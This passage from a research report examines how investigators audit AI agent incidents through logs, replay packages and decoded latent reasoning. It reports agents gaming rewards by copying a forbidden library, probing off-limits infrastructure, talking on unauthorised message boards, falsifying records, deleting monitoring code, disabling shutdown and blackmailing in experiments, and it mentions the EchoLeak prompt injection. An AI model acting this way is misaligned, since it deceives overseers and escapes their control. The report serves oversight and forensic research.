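OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly. One reacted to the message board with "We've found other agents!" But the claim is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what had happened. The system also examines actions, so the estimate doesn't show how much the reasoning text contributed. An alert also doesn't guarantee that anyone stops the agents. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised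 message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

Other evidence from OpenAI suggests that an alarm could work without the chain of thought. Its coding product has a mode in which a second model reviews riskier tool calls before they run. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. This is encouraging for overseeing latent reasoning, at least when an action looks dangerous by itself.

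Written reasoning also helped OpenAI trace the behaviour back to training. The company reviewed chains of thought, actions and outputs from past runs, and used millions of them to study how severe the misbehaviour was. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the main model. In one of those runs, agents increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure, and in one, serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

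One agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Someone searching only the agent's actions could have found this case, but they would have needed a good idea of what to look for. It is much easier to search text in which the agent explains what it is doing.

### What METR asked for and what it got

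In July, before its investigation, METR published a framework for investigating such incidents. The table compares the access the framework calls for, according to The Decoder, with the access the investigators got.

| What the framework calls for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and reproducing the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Nearly complete transcripts by the third visit, with no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
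| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since the agreed scope excluded causes in training |
| For deeper investigations, removing parts of the training data to test their influence | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

An investigator studying latent reasoning would most need to be able to run the model, because they would have to recompute any activations that nobody had saved. OpenAI had moved copies of the main model into restricted storage, so the obstacle was getting permission to run it. OpenAI had an obvious security reason to restrict access to a model that had just attacked another company, but an investigator could have worked with it under supervision.

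The investigation was also narrower in scope than METR's framework. It did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using improvised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but consider the arrangement completely inadequate. They object that there were only three investigators, who had six days, and that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Some of the investigators shared these concerns. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so much on AI, and METR's Ajeya Cotra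 wrote that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering access.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR's private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

METR defends the terms on several grounds. It took no payment beyond the free credit, and it says the text discloses anything else OpenAI removed that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI answered its questions, shared more data when asked and twice invited the investigators back. METR also worried that a harsh experience would discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admits that this worry affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions.

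This is a better defence of METR's answers than of the list of questions. The return visits improved the findings, since METR learned only on the third that agents had successfully falsified entries. But more transcripts couldn't help answer questions that the terms ruled out, and investigators who need the company's goodwill for the next incident can't easily insist on asking them.

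## Logging what an agent does

An event log is a time-stamped record of what an agent received, called, changed and sent. An agent that reasons in vectors still has to call a tool to delete a file or pay a bill, so its log can be as complete as the log of an agent that writes out its reasoning. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that this log is the right thing to audit. They want it to record tool calls, file operations, approvals and other actions that a policy might cover, but "not every latent model state".

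Suppose a company owes €18,400 to Halden Paper, whose bank account ends in 4410. Its purchasing agent instead sends the money to Haldane Paper, another supplier, whose account ends in 7702. Whether anyone can explain the mistake depends largely on what the log contains.

### The fields of a usable log

The log should contain everything the model read, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and every document the agent retrieved. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the public advisories on this flaw, known as EchoLeak, lacked the details needed to explain why the assistant complied. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the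 assistant's outputs to work that out.

A log needs the exact arguments and result of each tool call. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database, but not the query or the result. A similar log of the payment would show that the agent paid someone, but not the account number. The log also needs to include failed attempts. If a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent rewrites it until a person approves it, a log with only the final email makes it look as if nothing was blocked. Ezell and colleagues would also record the tool's state before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

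The log should record the agent's account, the person it was acting for and what it had permission to do. This record is much less useful if the account is shared. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a company's mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's own log shows three. A person could have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth.

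Developers often change models and prompts, so the log should also record the exact version of each and of the software around them. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone who tested Grok with a different system prompt could have missed the cause.

When agents work together, the log has to include their messages and show who delegated what to whom. If one agent hands a task to another and the log contains only the second agent's actions, an auditor can't use it to trace those actions back to the agent that delegated the task.

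Human approvals are easy to record badly. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a click in the agent's own chat window from a permission that a separate server issues for one recipient and one attachment. A manager's approval of the payment should likewise name the account and the amount, since "yes" alone could refer to either supplier. Even then, the log doesn't show what the manager understood. One unapproved payment is enough to disprove the claim that a person approves every payment, but proving the claim requires evidence that the log includes every payment.

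Every entry needs a time and an identifier that links it to the matching entries in other systems. The Hugging Face transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can check the rule from the log, however many other events it records.

### Which records can test which causes

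Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to investigate accidents, and sort the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, for example its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues define these errors by the agent's observable behaviour, so the category doesn't depend on the agent having a human-like mind. The table summarises which records they say help to test for each kind of cause.

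| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, logs of the surrounding software, design documents, change logs | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts, retrieved information, details of the tools | No | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model's outputs and actions, with times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact settings, and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

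An agent that uses latent reasoning doesn't produce the records in the third row. This has little effect on the study of system and contextual factors, which many other records cover. For cognitive errors, investigators have only the agent's outputs and actions, plus the settings and model access, which they would use mainly to reconstruct the incident.

Ezell and colleagues advise companies to put a redacted log in an incident report and keep the complete one for investigators who ask. The complete log should cover the surrounding software as well as the model. They suggest a default storage period that a company can extend after an incident, with longer periods for risky uses such as financial decisions. They give the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days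 could be too short for the wrong payment, which might come to light only when Halden Paper sends a reminder. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

### Who writes the log

The software that connects a model to its tools, called the harness, usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Agents can falsify records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, but logs can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this and one other type left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with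 GPT-5.5, and the records did not show that anything was missing.

Developers can protect a log with a hash chain, a method that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, each entry's hash covers its position, its content and the hash before it:

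h_i = H(h_{i−1}, i, entry_i)

The table shows a chain for the payment, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads Halden's invoice, account 4410 | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2. Agent sends €18,400 to account 7702 | 9c07 | 1d84 |
| 3. Bank confirms the payment | 5e2b | c690 |

An employee who wants to hide the mistake changes 7702 to 4410 in entry 2. When an auditor recalculates the hashes, entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash. Entry 3 doesn't match either, because its hash depends on entry 2's hash.

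If the employee controls the whole log, they can replace the stored hashes too. They can also delete entry 3, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain (*BioFirewall*, 2026). An outside party can detect both changes if it holds a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. For high-risk uses, *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, suggests sending the hash to an outside party after every privileged action.

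Suppose the harness writes 4410 in entry 2 when it sends the money to 7702. It calculates the hash from the false entry, so the chain will always verify. An outside copy of the hash doesn't help, because nobody changed the entry afterwards. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

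The bank's statement would expose the false payment entry, because the harness doesn't write the statement. Dai and colleagues built a more general version of this check. A program outside the harness records everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with every process started and every file changed. Comparing the two records shows what the harness left out or made up. The comparison caught all 28 falsifications. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. People who read only the harness's record noticed 37% of the alterations in an earlier set.

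It matters that the outside program watches both the model and the computer. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the record of the model's traffic contained the same false result. The outside program still caught the change in all 11 runs in which the test failed, because it had separately recorded the test process's exit code.

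The company running the agent could still rewrite the outside record. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched. This is a good safeguard when the provider is a different company. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and held the logs, so its copies would not have been independent. The overhead seems modest. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action and recording it in a tamper-evident log. Dai and colleagues' outside record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked.

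### What the log can explain about the wrong payment

With a complete log and an independent record to check it against, an investigator could separate most of the likely causes.

| Possible cause | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| A forged email gave false bank details | The email, with account 7702, among the documents the agent read |
| The user named the wrong supplier | "Haldane" in the request |
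| The supplier database returned the wrong entry | A search for Halden and a result with account 7702 |
| The harness altered the payment | 4410 in the model's output, 7702 in the call to the bank |
| The model confused two similar names | Correct details for both suppliers in what the agent read, 7702 in the model's output |
| The model knew the payment was wrong and made it anyway | Correct details for both suppliers in what the agent read, 7702 in the model's output |

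Auditors can use the log to rule out causes more easily than to prove them. If the log shows that no forged email reached the agent, then a forged email didn't cause the payment. If one did reach it, the agent may have followed the email, or it may have ignored the email and mixed up the names. Auditors would have to run the agent again without the email to find out.

The last two rows are identical. Later actions might help tell them apart, but only if a confused agent would be unlikely to take those actions. An honest but mistaken agent would also label the payment "Halden", but deleting the bank's notice would be harder to explain as a mistake. A pattern across many payments would be stronger evidence, for example if the errors always favoured the same account or occurred only when nobody was reviewing them.

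*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, describes an experiment with a similar pair of cases. The model's task is to send $500 to a friend whose address contains "thompson". In one version, the prompt also contains a hidden task to send the money to a nearly identical address containing "thompsom". In the other, the model does the honest task, and the researchers then edit its record so that every "thompson" becomes "thompsom". The payment looks the same in both. An auditor with a full log could distinguish the two cases because only one prompt contains the hidden task, but the log wouldn't help if the model had learned the bad goal in training.

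### Whether actions are enough

For some purposes, the model's motive doesn't matter. The payment harmed the company whatever the model was thinking, and an investigator can establish what happened without trusting anything the model wrote. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues similarly that, in routine work, nobody should accept a model's own statement that it has finished a task.

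James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes the most general case for security that doesn't depend on a model's words. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) uses "linguistic illegibility" to describe cases where a model's text, or the concepts researchers extract from its internals, don't represent how it reasons. He thinks this is always possible, because language models compute with activations and convert from language only at the input and back to language only at the output. If he's right, no safeguard that relies on reading the chain of thought, or on searching activations for concepts defined in words, can be completely sound. Latent reasoning would then make an existing problem worse, and decoding its vectors wouldn't fully solve it.

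Mickens recommends isolating the model and using taint tracking, which marks data the model produces and follows it through the system. A policy states in advance what such data must never influence. For instance, the company could forbid the agent's output from determining an account number, and have ordinary software copy the number from the supplier register using the original purchase order. This would have prevented the wrong payment whether the model was confused, deceived or dishonest. It works less well when the agent's job is to choose the supplier, because its output must then influence who gets paid. Mickens describes these mechanisms as a minimum safeguard to use alongside monitoring what models write.

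The main objection is that the same action can come from confusion, intent or a bad instruction, and each may need a different remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes the code monitoring it. Blocking destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough if the model was only trying to make a program faster, but a model that meant to escape oversight will look for a way around the block. The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent.

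The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers planted defamatory material about the company, apparently because it took the material for an attack and had learned in training to ignore such attacks. In another, models disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown, but stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing it took priority over finishing the task. Some of the explanations are less reassuring. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of one experiment, and deleting a sentence from the prompt reduced this only to 18%. The cases show that an action alone is poor evidence of intent, but they can't show how often bad actions are deliberate, because they were chosen for their benign explanations.

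Having only an event log is a serious problem for anyone investigating a model that reasons in vectors, because they have to guess the possible motives before looking for actions that would tell them apart. The essay notes that investigators read the chain of thought partly to find out which questions to ask, and that even a monitor that answered every yes-or-no question correctly wouldn't replace it. Without some hint, nobody would have thought to ask whether Claude had mistaken the planted material for an attack.

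## Keeping internal states and replaying a run

Investigators can examine an agent's activations after an incident only if the developer planned for it by storing either the activations themselves as the agent worked or a replay package. A replay package contains everything needed to run the same model again from the same point: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), inputs, settings, software and snapshots of its environment. Investigators can use it to recompute the activations. Stored activations take up far more space than a replay package, but recomputed ones may differ from the originals. The difference can be much larger if the agent reasoned in continuous thoughts than if it wrote words.

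### The cost of storing vectors

Suppose a model's activations have 8,192 numbers each, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per number. One continuous thought then takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB. A word token needs only two to four bytes, because it is stored as a position in the vocabulary list.

| What the developer keeps | Per step | Per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Word tokens | 2 to 4 bytes | 2 to 4 MB |
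| Continuous thoughts, one vector each | 16 KB | 16 GB |
| A looped model's state after each of four passes | 66 KB | 66 GB |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 1.3 TB |
| Activations from all 80 layers on each of four passes | 5.2 MB | 5.2 TB |

About 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. If each had taken a million latent steps, their continuous thoughts would have filled about 20 TB, which fits on one or two large hard drives. The activations from all layers would have filled about 1,600 TB. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents and couldn't have known in advance which ones would matter, so it would have had to store the vectors of all of them.

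An investigator doesn't need a stored copy of every layer. In the formula that Aswal and colleagues use for these models, each latent step depends on the question and on every vector the model has fed back so far. These vectors are inputs, like words in an ordinary model, so anyone who has them, the question and the weights can recompute every layer at every step. Storing 16 GB gives access to nearly everything in the 1.3 TB. In CODI, the vector to save is the one that comes out of the small network between steps. The developer must save the vectors at the precision the model used. If the model feeds back 32-bit numbers, the archive doubles in size.

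### Why a rerun can come out differently

Giving the agent the same prompt again isn't enough to replay a run. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked an open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They removed deliberate randomness by making the model always pick the highest-scoring token, but still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

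The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If only three digits are kept, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software often adds numbers in a different order when the batch is a different size. The answer to one customer's question can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

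Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Without such software, an exact rerun would need the same batch, which could include other people's data. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that some models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

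Differences between chips have a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models and prompts on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On competition mathematics at 16-bit precision, the length of a small reasoning model's answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. At 32-bit precision, the length didn't vary at all on that test. The 16-bit runs diverged where two words were almost equally likely. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but on another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. After one word changes, the rest of the run can be completely different, as *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing model providers, also notes. A rerun of the purchasing agent that paid the wrong supplier might therefore pay the right one.

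Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, aim to make results identical across chips, partly for auditing in regulated industries. Their software fixes the order of additions in the model's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. The output of those layers matched to the last bit on three types of Nvidia chip. Attention and some other parts still use standard software and could differ. A developer also has to use this software during the original run, because installing it after an incident can't reproduce the rounding of other software.

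### Recomputing from recorded words

If an agent reasoned in words, an investigator can feed the whole logged transcript to the model at once, like a long prompt, and the model will recompute its activations at every position. This is 3 to 10 times faster than generating the text, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The recomputed scores may favour a different word at some positions, but the replay still follows the original run because the recorded word is always used as the next input.

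Small rounding differences remain in the activations. They can grow from layer to layer, and attention passes them on to later positions, but no path from a recorded word to an activation goes through more layers than the model has. For a looped model, the limit is the number of layers multiplied by the number of passes. A longer transcript does not raise either limit. A looped model that writes out its steps is therefore almost as easy to replay as an ordinary one, provided the developer recorded how many times it looped.

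Karvonen and colleagues tested how closely a second run follows the recorded words. Most software picks a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

token = the i with the largest ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the score of token i, g_i is the noise and T is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. The noise comes from a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. A second run with the same seed has the same noise, so any difference in the chosen tokens comes from the scores. More than 98% of the tokens matched, even though some of the original runs used different chips or software.

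The same comparison can show whether an investigator has the right replay package. When the two setups were otherwise alike, a wrong seed or weights compressed to 4 bits stood out within a few hundred tokens. The test needs many tokens because slightly wrong setups still pick the right token more than 95% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed a more sensitive check, which requires the developer to save a small fingerprint of the activations during the original run. The developer multiplies an activation a by a random matrix P, which has far fewer rows than a has numbers, and stores the result, f = Pa. The investigator does the same with the recomputed activation and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. The check detected 4-bit compression after only two tokens. In the hardest case they tested, with different chips and a subtler change, it was nearly perfect at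 7.25 bytes per token, or about 7 MB per million tokens. A hash would not work because harmless rounding differences would also change it.

A fingerprint is too small to recover the activation from, so it can supplement a replay package but not replace it. It also can't prove that the model generated the text. Someone could write a transcript by other means, run the model over it and save valid fingerprints. Checking the tokens against the seed makes this much harder, because a forged transcript would have to match the tokens the model would sample with that seed almost everywhere.

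### When no word rounds off the error

Continuous thoughts are harder to recompute because the model never chooses a token between steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) describes choosing a token as a reset. If an error is too small to change which token scores highest, the model continues from the same embedding as it would without the error. With a continuous thought, the model feeds the error into the next step, which adds its own error.

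They derive how the error grows, assuming that each step adds a fresh random error:

average squared error after M steps = dσ² × (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

In this formula, d is the number of entries in the vector, σ is the typical error that one step adds to each entry, and L is the factor by which a step stretches the difference between two vectors. When L is 1, the fraction equals M. The table shows the squared error as a multiple of the squared error after one step.

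| Stretch per step (L) | After 6 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10 | about 900 million |

A replay can therefore stay close to the original run for a long time if the model shrinks differences, but it will drift away if the model stretches them even slightly. The formula applies the same stretch to every error at every step. Real models probably stretch some differences and shrink others, so it is better to treat the result as an upper limit than as a forecast.

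Zou and colleagues tested the idea by adding random noise to a GPT-2 model with six latent steps. On grade-school mathematics, the version that wrote out its reasoning stayed accurate until the noise passed a threshold, after which its accuracy dropped sharply. The Coconut version got worse from the smallest amounts of noise. Coconut was much less affected on a logic task, which they attribute to the task tolerating small deviations. A simpler explanation is that disturbing the latent steps should do little harm because models hardly need them on this task, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found.

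The noise in this experiment was artificial, and the rounding differences between two real chips may be much smaller. The experiment also covered only six steps, while an agent might take thousands. It supports the mechanism but doesn't show how far a real replay would drift.

Writing even a few words seems to help. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, trained models to write only the most important fifth of the words in each step and replace each stretch of the remaining words with one continuous thought. Their model held up better than Coconut on the same kind of noise test. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) reports a similar benefit from turning each step into language and back, although this takes more computation.

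The log of Zhou and colleagues' model would contain the written words, many of them numbers, and a marker for each latent step. The model chooses between writing a word and taking a latent step by checking whether a probability is at least 0.5. Near that threshold, a rounding difference during a replay could replace a word with a latent step. An investigator can use the markers to force the same choices as in the original run.

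The most reliable solution is to save the continuous thought vectors. The investigator can then feed in the recorded vector at every step, as they would a recorded word, so errors no longer carry over from one step to the next. If the replay package leaves out the vectors, the replay may start from the same place but diverge from the original run. The vectors take up 16 KB per step, so they seem well worth keeping.

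### Random starting states

Some looped models add another source of randomness. For example, Geiping and colleagues' model starts its loop from random noise. Saving the seed takes a few bytes, while saving the noise itself at 16 bits per number takes about 10 KB per token. But a seed works only if the replay uses the same random-number generator and draws from it in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, also stresses that a seed controls only deliberate randomness, not the effects of rounding.

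Losing the seed may not prevent a useful replay. Geiping and colleagues chose the random start partly to encourage the model to settle into the same state regardless of where it begins. An investigator could run the loop from several random starts and compare the results. If they agree, the original starting point probably made little difference.

Developers could also avoid the problem by using a fixed start. Ouro, for example, starts its loop from the embeddings of the words, which are the same every time. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs feature by feature and found no consistent benefit from a random start. The other features of Geiping's design did help, so a developer could probably keep those and use a fixed start without losing much performance.

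### What else belongs in the package

The package needs the exact weights of the version that acted, in their original number format. A standard model with the dimensions used above has roughly 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 GB at 16 bits. Eight million continuous thoughts would take up the same space, but the developer has to store the weights only once per version. If the developer trains the model further after an incident, it has to keep the earlier version too. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, can also help investigators find when a behaviour first appeared. Geiping and colleagues published some of theirs along with the training data and code. For a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer for access to the weights and checkpoints.

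The software matters almost as much. Karvonen and colleagues found that running one model with a different program changed the results about as much as storing the model's working memory at half the precision. A package should therefore include the program, with its version and settings, and name the type and number of chips.

It is also easy to save the wrong input. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 models inserts a date into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, apparently identical runs received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of outputs differed for this reason alone. The package should contain the final text the model received, after the software has filled in every template.

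Context compaction creates a similar problem in long runs. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. An investigator who replays a later step with the full history is therefore giving the model information it didn't have during the run. The log has to contain the original text, the summary and the point at which one replaced the other. If the agent reasons in vectors, the log should also show which continuous thoughts the harness kept and which it dropped.

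*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum for reproducing an incident. From these records, an investigator needs only the text the agent read, including the bank's replies, to recompute the activations behind the wrong payment. To restart the agent with edited evidence and see what it does, they also need an environment that can respond to new actions. They can restore the files from a snapshot taken just before the payment, but not the state of the bank's systems. The restarted agent might ask for a balance it never requested the first time, and if it were connected to the real bank, it could send another €18,400.

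The essay suggests using a language model to simulate replies from outside services. This is reasonable for a balance enquiry, where any plausible number might do. It is riskier if the agent's behaviour depends on the details of the replies, or if the agent notices they look fake. An investigator should at least mark which replies are recorded and which are simulated.

### What developers keep

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. This is valuable to investigators because nobody can recreate lost weights exactly. It may not cover research prototypes that the company tests only briefly, which can also cause incidents.

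To replay a run, an investigator needs the text to feed into the model as well as the weights. Under Anthropic's 30-day default retention period in 2025, that text could be deleted many years before the model. Preserving a model doesn't guarantee access either. OpenAI still had the main model from the Hugging Face incident, but METR couldn't run it.

A developer could limit the cost of storing vectors by deleting them after a set time unless someone reports a problem. That time has to be long enough for someone to notice the problem. OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face breach, so deleting vectors after a week would have erased those from the start of the attack.

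### The risks of the archive

A vector can contain private information even if it looks meaningless. The method Dilgren and Wiegreffe used to read 30, 40 and 70 from Coconut's vectors might also recover part of an account number from a purchasing agent's vectors. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short texts word for word from text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent passages. Continuous thoughts serve a different purpose, so the rate may not apply to them, but a developer shouldn't treat stored vectors as anonymous.

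Saved internal states are also harder to redact than text. An employee can black out a name in a log, but information in a vector is usually spread over many numbers. If a customer asks a company to delete their data, searching the text for their name won't find the vectors the model computed from that data. The company needs an index that links every vector to the run and the person it came from. Redacting the text also interferes with replays, because the model computes different activations when a name is missing from the prompt. The developer therefore has to keep an unredacted copy for replays under tight restrictions and give most people the redacted one.

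The rest of the package is at least as sensitive. File snapshots can contain passwords and access keys, such as the Hugging Face credentials that agents found and shared in July. Replacing those credentials after an incident makes the archived copies harmless. The weights are a bigger problem, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It would be safer to store the weights separately from the inputs and let investigators run replays on the developer's isolated machines.

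The archive also needs protection from the agent, which could delete or replace the stored vectors if it had access to them. As with the event log, the program that saves the vectors should run outside the agent's environment and send a hash of each file to an outside party, who doesn't need to see the personal data in the files.

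## Decoding the continuous thoughts of research models

After retrieving or recomputing an agent's vectors, an investigator still has to work out what they mean. A decoder is any method that turns vectors into words or labels. Researchers test decoders mostly on small models that solve arithmetic and logic problems, because they know the correct steps and can check the decoder's output against them. The decoders recover the expected steps quite often. In several experiments, though, a model gave much the same answers after researchers replaced its vectors with unrelated ones.

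### Two simple decoders

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reuses the last step of an ordinary model. A researcher takes the matrix W, which normally scores the possible next tokens, and applies it to a vector that the model would not have turned into text:

p = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the vector, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and p contains a probability for every token. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has only three tokens, whose rows in W are (2, 0) for "30", (0, 2) for "40" and (−1, 1) for "plus". Without the rescaling, the scores are 4, 2 and −1 and the probabilities are 88%, 12% and less than 1%, so the researcher would read this vector as "30".

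A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on vectors with known labels:

p(label) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the number b, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the vector (2, 1) gives 2 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 73%. A probe can detect a property that no single word describes, such as whether the model's answer will be wrong, but it needs labelled examples and detects only what researchers trained it to detect. The logit lens needs no training but returns only tokens.

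### Recovering the steps of a sum

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to the Coconut model that worked out how long Carmen spent on 3 ten-minute crosswords and 8 five-minute sudokus. The table lists some of the three highest-scoring tokens at each position.

| Position | High-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| First vector | 3, 10 |
| Second vector | 30, 20 |
| Third vector | an end-of-text marker, "whereas" |
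| Fourth vector | 5, 8 |
| Fifth vector | 40, 44 |
| Sixth vector | 30, an end-of-text marker |
| Output after the sixth vector | 70, 74 |

This case is unusually clear because the numbers for each multiplication appear just before the result, and the model reaches 70 at the end. But no vector has a multiplication or addition sign near the top, so a reader has to guess how the numbers are combined. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that such signs rarely appear in these models.

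They tested how common such cases are with Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of a Llama model with one billion parameters. A program listed the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position and searched backwards from the answer. For Carmen, it would look for 30 and 40 before 70, then for the numbers used to calculate each of them. With Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the standard solution for 54% of correct answers. This rose to 65% when it accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when it could also take numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with the question's numbers but only 8% to 17% without them, because their vectors mostly contained the results of calculations, not the numbers used in them.

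Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether ten tokens per position were enough to find almost any solution by chance. They searched for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length, and even the one found most often turned up only 2% to 8% of the time. More worryingly, the program found a correct solution in the vectors behind 24% to 36% of the wrong answers. In those cases the vectors represented a wrong solution more strongly, so an investigator who stopped at the first sensible chain of numbers could pick one the model hadn't followed.

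An investigator usually has no list of correct steps to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that guesses the steps and tests each guess by editing the question. If the 30 comes from 3 × 10, changing the crossword time from 10 to 12 minutes should change the 30 to 36. They made three edits per step on 460 questions. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a complete chain of steps leading to 93% of correct answers when at least one of the three edits had to change the result as predicted, and to 67% when all three had to.

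The method's success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower on wrong answers. This is a serious drawback for investigators, who mostly want to explain actions that went wrong. It may matter less when an agent does harm on purpose, because the agent may well be calculating correctly. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model also lowered the success rate by up to 49 points, while CODI's rate hardly changed.

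### Readable vectors that do not drive the answer

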